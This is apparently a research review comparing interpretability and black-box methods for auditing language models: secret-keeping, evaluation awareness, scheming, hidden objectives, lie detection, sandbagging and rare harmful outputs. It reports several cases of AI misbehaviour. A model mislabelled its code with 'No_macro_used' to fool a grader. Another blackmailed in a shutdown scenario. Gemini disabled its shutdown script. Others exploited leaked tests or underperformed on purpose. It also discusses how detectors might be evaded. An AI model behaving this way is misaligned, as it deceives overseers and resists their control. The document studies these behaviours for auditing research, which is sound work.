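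On ordinary requests, the guesser succeeded more often in most settings with logit-lens tokens or SAE features than with the exchange alone. On direct demands, where these internals tools could be compared with black-box methods, the black-box methods mostly did better. Prefill and a related method, in which the model completes a partly written user message, revealed both the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. The internals tools improved on the exchange alone but did much worse than that. Almost nothing worked on Taboo, where training had strongly suppressed the English word itself, though prefill succeeded noticeably more often when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

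Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results of tools that read internals by noting that a model can refuse a direct demand without using the secret. The secret is then absent from many of the activations the tools read. An investigator could look instead at moments when the model has to use the secret, such as when it writes a hint. But a guesser can often work out the secret word from the hint.

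How the models were trained also affected which methods won. In an earlier draft, the training data for the Taboo and gender models included no unrelated conversations. This narrow training left traces in the models' activations that made internals tools unrealistically successful on Taboo. The final versions were trained on ten times as many unrelated examples as relevant ones. The encoded-instruction task has the opposite weakness, because any Base64 decoder would recover the instruction exactly. The researchers avoided this by choosing a guesser that can't read Base64.

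These models were trained not to report their secrets, but prefill still worked on two of the three. Many companies' interfaces don't let customers write part of the model's reply, and even fewer let them write part of the user's message for the model to finish. But this rarely gives internals methods an advantage, because someone who can read a model's activations can usually prefill it too. Cywiński and colleagues add that an ordinary conversation over several turns might also have uncovered the secrets.

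### Training language models to describe activations

Activation oracles did better on these secrets than earlier internals tools, and they work on states nobody has labelled because of how they were trained. Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds of training example, one of which, predicting nearby text, needs no labels. The oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict up to 20 tokens just before or after them, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like from ordinary text. When the total was held at 400,000 examples, replacing some of the labelled data with these predictions improved most test scores. Training on the full million examples gave the best results. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

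The oracle is trained only on activations from the original model. To find a secret, it has to interpret activations from a fine-tuned copy, which works if fine-tuning has left most of the representations as they were. On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier internals tool. On the encoded instruction, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. The exception was presumably the encoded instruction, where prefill had done so well. The oracle also needs only one question, whereas the earlier tools used pipelines tuned to each task. But most of its Taboo answers were wrong, and it gives wrong answers without any sign of doubt.

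In another test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad financial, medical or sporting advice. The oracle helped an auditing agent identify the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as a method that needed tuning for each model. Both did slightly better than black-box approaches.

In a natural-language autoencoder, the copy of the model that describes activations produces nonsense at first, because it has never been given a vector from the middle of the network in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text. They trained the describer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the second copy, the reconstructor, to produce the activation from the summary. This training alone recovered 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations.

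Reinforcement learning then rewards the describer for reducing the reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the descriptions readable. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to mean what they appear to mean, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers tested for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

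The autoencoder has one advantage over an oracle for finding unexpected states because it receives no question. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may guess "yes" because the question suggests it. An early version of Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. A developer who had seen only the Russian reply could have searched the data for mismatched languages, but the descriptions made that search an obvious step.

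### Unspoken recognition of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers worry about it because a model might behave better in a test than in use. Some models state this recognition in their reasoning, where readers can count the cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so.

The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and obtained a description of the activation at each token. A second language model judged whether each description referred to a test or benchmark, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. The method flagged a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if the judge found such a reference in any of its 50 descriptions. On coding sessions from real use inside Anthropic, it flagged 2 of 50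 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

The measure is sensitive to rare errors because one description in 50 is enough to count a transcript. If each description had a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the method would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The comparison with real use guards against this, but 50 transcripts give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare evaluations and don't claim that a figure of 20 per cent means the model is suspicious 20 per cent of the time.

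Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Making the wording of 11 evaluations more realistic lowered the measure of this belief or left it unchanged in every case, although several differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction.

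Both checks leave room for doubt. Making the prompts more realistic changes their text, so another language model reading only the prompts would probably also find the new ones less like a test. Steering leaves the text unchanged, but it inserts the concept that the describer is supposed to find. This shows that the describer can detect the concept, but it is weaker evidence of how often the concept arises without steering.

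The obvious black-box alternative is to show the model its own transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer descriptions of the model's activations. When the model answers a follow-up question, it can connect clues that it had not connected at the time, whereas the describer sees only one activation and has less to reason from. The model might also lie. They acknowledge that the point about connecting clues is speculation. Running both methods on the same transcripts would show how much they differ, but disagreements would be hard to score because there is no record of what the model believed.

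Another example comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added a variable named `No_macro_used`, set to true. Descriptions of the model's internals mentioned a presumed grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. The model wrote none of this down. A reader of the script could see the macro and the false label, but the internals added a reason for the label, which helps in deciding whether it was a mistake or a lie.

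### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper readout, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

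which is the average effect of a small change in the activation at token $t$ on the final activation at token $t'$, for $t$ itself and all later tokens in a thousand texts. They multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and then apply the logit lens to the result. Averaging over many texts is meant to pick out what the model is generally ready to talk about, as opposed to what it happens to be saying.

In one demonstration, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", the value of $3^2$, and then "seven", the correct answer. The copied sentence gave no sign of the calculation.

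To test cause and effect, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. The lens can express only part of each concept's representation, accounting for 6 or 7 per cent of its variance. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent, and that effect vanished when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the part the lens can express. According to Anthropic, Claude still conversed normally when researchers blocked the part the lens can express, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

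These results partly clarify what it means for a model to have a state it cannot report. Most of what a model represents lies outside the part that drives its reports, but asking can bring information into that part. When the model only had to continue a passage, it correctly chose an adjective without the word "adjective" appearing in the lens. When it was asked which part of speech came next, the word appeared and the model answered correctly. An experiment by Bogdan and Lindsey, which Gurnee and colleagues cite, gives stronger evidence of states that a model cannot report. A model can store the same fact about a person in different forms depending on whether the text is currently discussing that person, and direct questions can retrieve the fact only from the form used for the current person.

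The Jacobian lens is therefore an odd tool for finding states a model is unable to report, because it detects words the model is ready to say. It is better suited to states that the model could express but doesn't. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its answer without saying so. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, so the model had apparently recognised an attempt to manipulate it. In another experiment, researchers prefilled Sonnet 4.5's reply with the option it liked less. The model argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases, while the lens showed a capitalised "BUT" immediately after the prefilled words. However, the researchers already knew which option the model preferred because they had asked it.

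Gurnee and colleagues tested how evaluation awareness affects Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in a fictional scenario. The model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The researchers removed the directions for about 30 tokens, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", from the model's middle layers. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs.

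The fall to 3 per cent is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers removed directions defined by their power to make the model say those words. The blackmail is better evidence, because none of the listed words relate to it. It suggests that recognising the test had prevented blackmail in some runs, although in the other 93 per cent the model still declined, often on ethical grounds. But in this scenario the model usually stated that recognition in its reasoning, so a reader could have found it in 71 per cent of the runs without examining the model's internals.

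### Reading the chain of thought instead

For most of the states discussed here, the strongest alternative to reading internals is reading the chain of thought. It is written in words, a language model can read all of it with little compute, and it can contain a whole argument, whereas the Jacobian lens gives a list of tokens. When Gemini disabled its shutdown script, its chain of thought directly showed the conflict between two instructions.

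Reading a model's output can also beat an internals method at that method's own task. On a blackmail evaluation of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's internal states showed less awareness of being tested than its written responses did. A sample of fifty random tokens from a response of several thousand will usually miss the one passage where the model mentions a test. Sampling more tokens might not have been enough, because even the descriptions of tokens right beside that passage showed no awareness.

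Reading the chain of thought works only if a reader can follow the reasoning (legibility) and the reasoning includes what influenced the answer (faithfulness). The reasoning of the model that gave even numbers for a reward it never mentioned was not faithful. The same was true in a study cited by Cywiński and colleagues, where models exploited leaked test cases for coding problems without disclosing it. Newer models do not necessarily meet these conditions better. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability, roughly how much an overseer can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. When monitorability falls, reading the chain of thought becomes a weaker baseline, which leaves more for internals methods to add.

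The Jacobian lens results also suggest which states are likely to stay out of the text. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were visible in the lens at any one point. The model could hold two ideas at once, but had difficulty doing several steps of arithmetic silently while holding another idea. If that is a real limit on silent reasoning, the model would probably have to write out a long, complicated plan in its chain of thought, but would not have to write out a brief recognition such as "this is a test". Internals methods would then be most likely to help with short, simple states. The limit may partly reflect what the lens can detect. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model could carry out a well-practised bad behaviour automatically, and that this might not show up in either the lens or the written reasoning.

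## Models that may shape their outputs strategically

A model might also choose its outputs to mislead the people checking it. Researchers call a model that does this to get around safety measures a schemer. If a schemer recognises tests and behaves well in them, a thousand clean transcripts provide little evidence of what it will do later. If it passes every test that a trustworthy model passes, the likelihood ratio stays at 1, as it did for the X-rays from two hospitals, but here the model causes this by choosing its outputs.

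Reading internals might work better than black-box methods here because training has rewarded the model's outputs and hasn't rewarded its activations for hiding deception. A model that plans to deceive presumably has to represent something about the plan, so a readout of its activations could differ from a trustworthy model's even when every transcript is the same. Pando tested a crude version of this case with models that gave misleading explanations, and relevance patching kept a small lead.

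### What the argument assumes

One premise of the case for reading internals is that nobody has trained the model's internals against the detector. Developers can ensure this by leaving the detector out of training, but they may be tempted to use it as a source of reward. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training against lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion, depending partly on the detector's true positive rate. Developers can also leave an output classifier out of training, so the difference between the two is one of degree. Training has already rewarded outputs that satisfy human and automated graders, so a new classifier that looks for the same things as those graders starts at a disadvantage.

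The argument also assumes that a model can't control its activations at will. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did arithmetic without writing it down when researchers asked it to, so models have some control over their internal computation. None of the experiments below tests whether a model could also control how its activations look to a detector.

Finally, the detector has to generalise from known cases. Nobody has labelled activations from a model that was really scheming, so researchers train detectors on substitutes, such as activations from a model told to play a dishonest character. A detector trained this way may miss real scheming because it has only learned to recognise role-play.

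Detectors that read internals can also be defeated, so an investigator has to check these premises in each case.

### Raising the level of concealment

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models.

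In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly models conceal their behaviour. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others need the right context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

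The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two strengths of training against confession. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated attacker extracted confessions, and a language model rewrote those replies to remove anything revealing. The weaker training fine-tuned the models on the rewritten replies. The stronger training used a method called KTO to penalise the original confessions as well.

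The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and it had one extra tool in every configuration except the default. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box methods with scaffolding, in which an auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts, ran them on the target and returned all the results. Scaffolded text completion, in which the target continues raw text outside any conversation, reached 58.0 per cent. Having the target write the user's messages reached 53.2 per cent, and prefill reached 51.6 per cent. Without scaffolding, the same three techniques scored between 34.5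 and 35.0 per cent, no better than chat, so the gain came from the number and variety of prompts.

The internals tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The table shows how they and the scaffolded tools did on each group of 14 models.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average of the five internals tools | Scaffolded black-box tools |
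|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% with text completion |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% with text completion |
| Conversations | Weaker | Within a point of chat alone | Modest gains |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

Text completion's overall figure of 58.0 per cent comes largely from the models trained on documents. The four groups are the same size, so the tool must have averaged only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. It does better after document training probably because a model that has learned from documents about itself reproduces some of their content when it continues raw text. No tool worked well on the best-concealed models, where nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone.

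### Why internals tools did not gain from concealment

As the training against confession got stronger, the internals tools went from beating chat to doing worse than chat. If the argument were right about these models, the internals tools would have stayed effective while black-box tools became less so. Training against the detectors can't explain this result, because Sheshadri and colleagues selected the training replies by their text and never by a readout of the model's internals.

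Part of the fall may come from one tool, steering towards honesty. It succeeded in only 22.3 per cent of runs overall, about 13 points below chat alone, which lowers a five-tool average by 2.6 points. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. On the easiest group, honesty steering was 11 points below chat, which implies that the other four internals tools averaged about 51 per cent, 11 points above chat. On the groups with stronger training, the other four may have come close to matching chat, which would be no advantage but a better result than the average suggests.

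The models also concealed their behaviour in only some of their outputs, a gap that a schemer controlling everything it wrote would not leave. They had learned not to confess as the assistant, but they leaked information elsewhere, as the secret-keeping models did under prefill. For example, with chat alone the agent rarely discovered that one model favoured Anthropic researchers, and no internals tool helped. When an auxiliary model had the target write user messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, both with the weaker training against confession.

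The SAEs, the logit lens and the activation oracles were also limited to activations from 50 general questions of the kind an investigator might ask. A model that behaves differently only with Anthropic researchers probably doesn't need that rule to answer a general question, so the activations may not have contained it. The black-box tools covered more situations because the auxiliary model kept writing new ones.

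Finally, the agent often had the evidence but didn't use it well, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One planted behaviour was to write code that passes specific test cases without solving the problem. SAE features on that model related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Summaries of test conversations with another model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for flattery. A better agent might get more from every tool, so the ranking of tools could change.

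Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations, so these models should have been easier for internals tools than a real schemer would be. It is therefore discouraging for the current tools that they showed no advantage over black-box methods. The result is weaker evidence about the argument for reading internals, because none of the models gave misleading outputs throughout.

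### Hidden objectives and lies

In 2025 Marks and colleagues had human teams investigate a model with a concealed objective. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, and it developed a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The researchers also trained it to hide this goal, for example by making up another reason for adding chocolate.

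Three of the four teams found the objective, but that count doesn't show whether internals tools gave them the answer. Black-box methods could also uncover it. Prefilling the model's reply, or prompting it to write as someone other than the assistant, produced text suggesting knowledge of the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes automated agents that investigate models in place of human teams. A person must still review the many suspicious transcripts that an agent's broad search produces.

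Wang and colleagues compared methods in five settings, one of which used the same model. For two others, they trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 either to fail at math problems unless the prompt contained a password, or to obey an instruction written in cipher and deny knowing what it meant. The remaining two used Sonnet 3.7 without special training. In one, it gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. In the other, it lied when the system prompt gave it a role that encouraged lying. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it was false.

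Wang and colleagues did not let any method, whether probe, prompt or fine-tuning, use labels or demonstrations that required an understanding of the setting. They reasoned that honesty matters most where nobody can check the answers. Because of this rule, the comparison directly tests whether methods generalise from known cases.

Fine-tuning and prompting worked best. Without any intervention, the models were honest on 27 per cent of queries. Fine-tuning on unrelated conversations, in which the model answers honestly despite a prompt that encourages deception, raised this to 52 per cent, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65 per cent. On the model with the hidden objective, fine-tuning reached 36 per cent and prompting only 10 per cent. But when that model was asked each question four times with an honesty prompt, at least one reply was honest about as often as a single reply was with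 the best method.

Asking a model whether its own transcript contained falsehoods detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82. Using the honesty-tuned model as the judge raised this to 0.88, while a steered model scored 0.54, close to chance. Linear probes did badly in early tests on two settings, and the researchers stopped working on them. They caution that the methods they dropped might have improved with more development, and note that probing and steering have helped in audits of Anthropic's own models.

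An internals method did perform best in one setting. An SAE feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 for the correct multiple-choice answer identified every lie in the model's answers to questions with a harmful purpose. This feature was chosen to suit the setting, which the general comparison didn't allow. An investigator with the same freedom could have exposed every lie by asking each question again without the harmful purpose, as in Tyagi and Heimersheim's honesty task.

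Self-judgement's strong score of 0.82 partly reflects the models tested. Three of them had learned to lie, but this didn't reliably make them defend their lies when asked in another context. A scheming model would have a reason to defend its lies, so the score may not carry over to one. In this comparison, probes and steering did not beat asking the model when asking still worked.

Some of the models used in this kind of research may not be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes that the sky is blue. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving review seven families of models trained to deceive and find limited evidence in most of them that the model holds the belief it supposedly lies about. If there is no hidden belief, a detector that finds nothing hasn't failed. The researchers therefore built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify.

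Anthropic points out that a lie detector is also limited because it scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. For example, the model can deliberately do badly at a task.

### Models that pretend to be weaker

Sandbagging means concealing a capability during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team supplied five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

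Two of the five models were sandbaggers, meaning they performed below their ability unless the input contained a password. The password let the researchers prove that the ability was there. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked ordinary. The other three models were benign and performed normally, though the red team had given two of them odd habits to confuse the blue team.

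The rules allowed the red team to train against black-box tests but not against detectors that read activations. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to the conditions in the argument for reading internals, because training had shaped the outputs to mislead and nobody had trained the activations against the detector.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, the team had to assign a probability of at least 90 per cent to every sandbagger and at most 50 per cent to every benign model.

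| Model | What it was | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd verbal habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The red team won both phases. The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, worse than guessing. Its probabilities were probably exaggerated, since the rules rewarded confidence. After the first phase it recommended deploying only Cedar. It had found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, and prompts improved Cedar's scores less than they improved the scores of some benign models. The blue team also found Yew's behaviour suspicious, although Yew was just the team's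 own trusted reference model with added layers that did nothing.

The probes had pointed to Cedar, the only model with high scores across many evaluations. The blue team had trained them on each model's activations while it played an honest or dishonest character making statements about the world. Later analysis found that Cedar's scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct. Probes trained on role-played dishonesty had therefore generalised to a model whose transcripts showed no sign of sandbagging, which is broadly consistent with the argument.

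The probe did not generalise to Oak, where its scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging. The blue team discarded the probe after a check in which they told the model to underperform. The habits of Baobab and Oak also set off false alarms. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not with a larger and more varied set. The blue team couldn't tell which signals to believe and gave the probes little weight, including the one that was right about Cedar.

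Fine-tuning then did better than the probes. The blue team trained a model on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much its score rose. Cedar improved so much on so many tasks that the team reversed its verdict. The team ran out of time to fine-tune Yew or to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges. When it was tried on those challenges after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so some of the gain from fine-tuning was probably ordinary learning. Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it.

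One demonstration was enough to remove the sandbagging in every case, so Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train it away rather than rely on detecting it. The probes had no advantage for removing sandbagging, but on Cedar they did better than transcripts and prompts, which is useful to an investigator who can't fine-tune the model or who wants to know whether it was hiding something.

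Fine-tuning needs a correct demonstration from the right task. Training Oak on other tasks barely changed its hacking score. For open-ended research, nobody may be able to write a correct example or judge the model's attempts, which is the obstruction Marks describes as an overseer knowing too little. A probe trained on simple true and false statements needs neither, so it might help here in a way that fine-tuning can't. But the game couldn't test this, because its tasks had clear right answers.

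The results are hard to extend to other models. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and a password may be easier to train away than a strategy a model has reasons to use. Cedar and Oak may also have learned to underperform by reflex from imitating a weaker model, without understanding that they were doing it on purpose. Taylor and colleagues think probes might work better on a model that understood it was underperforming, though questioning the model might too.

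They also tried SAEs after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak related to errors, hedging and refusal. But in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature on the evaluations was about declining an unethical request. An auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have concluded that this model was sandbagging too.

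### Clearing a model and making a case against it

Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* estimates how much evidence a developer would need before treating a model as safe from scheming. Suppose the developer wants to block 95 per cent of schemers and only 10 per cent of other models. Passing must then be $0.90/0.05 = 18$ times as likely for a trustworthy model as for a schemer. The essay rounds this likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, to 20. If one model in five is a schemer, the developer would deploy a schemer about 1 per cent of the time.

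According to the essay, behavioural testing might provide a Bayes factor of 2 against scheming, which would lower the probability from 20 per cent to about 11, but it probably can't provide a factor of 10. A capable schemer could behave well whenever its situation might be a test, and a harmless model can appear to be scheming because models make strange mistakes, as the blue team found with Yew. Searching harder for bad behaviour doesn't settle the matter, since enough searching can make almost any model misbehave. The essay accepts that behavioural tests could still give strong evidence that a model is scheming.

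Internals methods also struggle to meet this standard. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a technique gives the right verdict gets a Bayes factor of only $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and a probe that worked on Cedar and failed on Oak doesn't justify that much confidence. But Bayes factors multiply when two methods fail independently. A behavioural test with a factor of 2 and a readout with a factor of 9 would together give 18, about what the developer needs. Another behavioural test would add less, because a schemer that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. A readout could therefore be worth adding even if it were no more accurate than the behavioural test, as long as it failed for different reasons.

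Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence of scheming from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing the model. One of its examples is a deception probe that fires more when the model gets a fake opportunity to escape. Even if the probe had strong support, people would want to see the model do something bad that they could understand. The sandbagging game supports this, since the blue team didn't trust the probe that was right even though it had built its probes itself.

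Not everyone accepts this. In the discussion of *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, the essay's author says Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to think that analysing a model's circuits is the main way to get definitive evidence of scheming. How much proof is needed also depends on the decision. A developer who suspects a model because of a probe result can monitor it more closely without convincing anyone outside the company. The essay allows for this, and for agreements made in advance about how to respond to a positive result. It also accepts that a readout could be enough if it showed harmful reasoning that closely predicted what the model then did.

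The two Redwood arguments are compatible, because bad behaviour that people can understand is strong evidence that a model is unsafe, even though good behaviour is only weak evidence that it is safe. Together they suggest using internals to find bad behaviour. AuditBench did this with a model that has a hidden bias against regulating AI. SAE features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to question the model on AI policy until the bias showed. On the version trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefill or scaffolded text completion, neither of which had access to activations.

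## Rare events and situations that cannot be staged

Even a model that conceals nothing can fail too rarely for anyone to notice before release. Failures can be rare for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Harmful requests may be a tiny part of a service's traffic, a model may answer a particular prompt harmfully only once in a million attempts, or the bad behaviour may depend on a situation that no tester can construct.

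### A few harmful requests in heavy traffic

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are attempts at serious misuse. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the bad requests (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate). It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If $\pi$ is the fraction of requests that are bad, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

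$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Better recall hardly helps, since even perfect recall would add only ten true alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, roughly a hundredth of what it was.

A probe and a text classifier with the same false-positive and false-negative rates raise the same number of false alarms on the same traffic, so a low base rate alone is not a reason to read activations. To be worth using, the probe has to make fewer mistakes than the classifier or use little enough compute to screen traffic for a more accurate second detector.

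AUROC, the usual measure, can hide large differences in false alarms. Suppose a detector scores every bad request above 99.9 per cent of the ordinary ones but below the remaining 0.1 per cent. Its AUROC is 0.999, yet any threshold low enough to catch one bad request also raises 10,000 false alarms. DeepMind's probe for harmful intent, which scored above 0.999, might be far better than this, but neither that score nor a test set of 3,850 prompts can show it. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless requests, the 95 per cent upper limit on its false-positive rate is about $3/n$. Even if all 3,850 prompts were harmless, that limit would be 0.08 per cent. Showing a rate below 9 in a million would take about 330,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

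### Outputs too improbable to sample

If a harmful output has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A 95 per cent chance requires about $3/p$ attempts, or 3 million for a one-in-a-million output. The relative error of a sampling estimate of $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so estimating that output's probability to within 10 per cent would take about 100 million attempts.

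According to a report cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million failure could occur thousands of times daily. Small tests miss many such failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

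Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made an early attempt to do better than sampling. They studied a simplified problem in which a small transformer of one, two or four layers reads a random input and outputs its highest-scoring token. The task is to estimate how often it outputs one particular token. They focused on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to check the estimates.

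They compared two ways of estimating such a fraction. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for having searched. If $P(x)$ is the ordinary probability of an input and $Q(x)$ its probability under the search, then

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model outputs the token on } x\}\right]$$

Suppose the search finds the token on one input in ten, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times more likely to appear in the search than normally. Five hundred samples would then include about 50 successes, each with weight 0.00001, and the estimate would be one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to guide the search, so this is an internals method by the definition used here, even though it runs the real model on real inputs.

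Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model would produce a target token without searching for an input that triggers it. It collects final-layer activations from ordinary inputs and splits each into the part that makes the token more likely and the remainder. Then it pairs each of these parts with every remainder and counts how many combinations would produce the token. With 10,000 activations this gives 100 million combinations, including some unlike any activation from the sampled inputs.

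Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. This is probably partly because importance sampling counts only real successes, while extrapolation assumes that the two parts of an activation vary independently. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that extrapolation removes only the correlation between the parts, which doesn't make them independent. On the same benchmark, they found that extrapolation overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

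Wu and Hilton also give a reason to distrust the ranking. They adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They did this because importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero, and their score is infinite when the estimate is zero.

Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without that adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero, and added an activation method of their own. This method starts with a population of activations and measures how far each is from producing the target token. It discards the farthest, copies the rest, and shifts the copies slightly while keeping them typical of the original inputs. Repeating these steps lets it estimate a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If half the population survives each of twenty rounds, the estimate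 is about one in a million.

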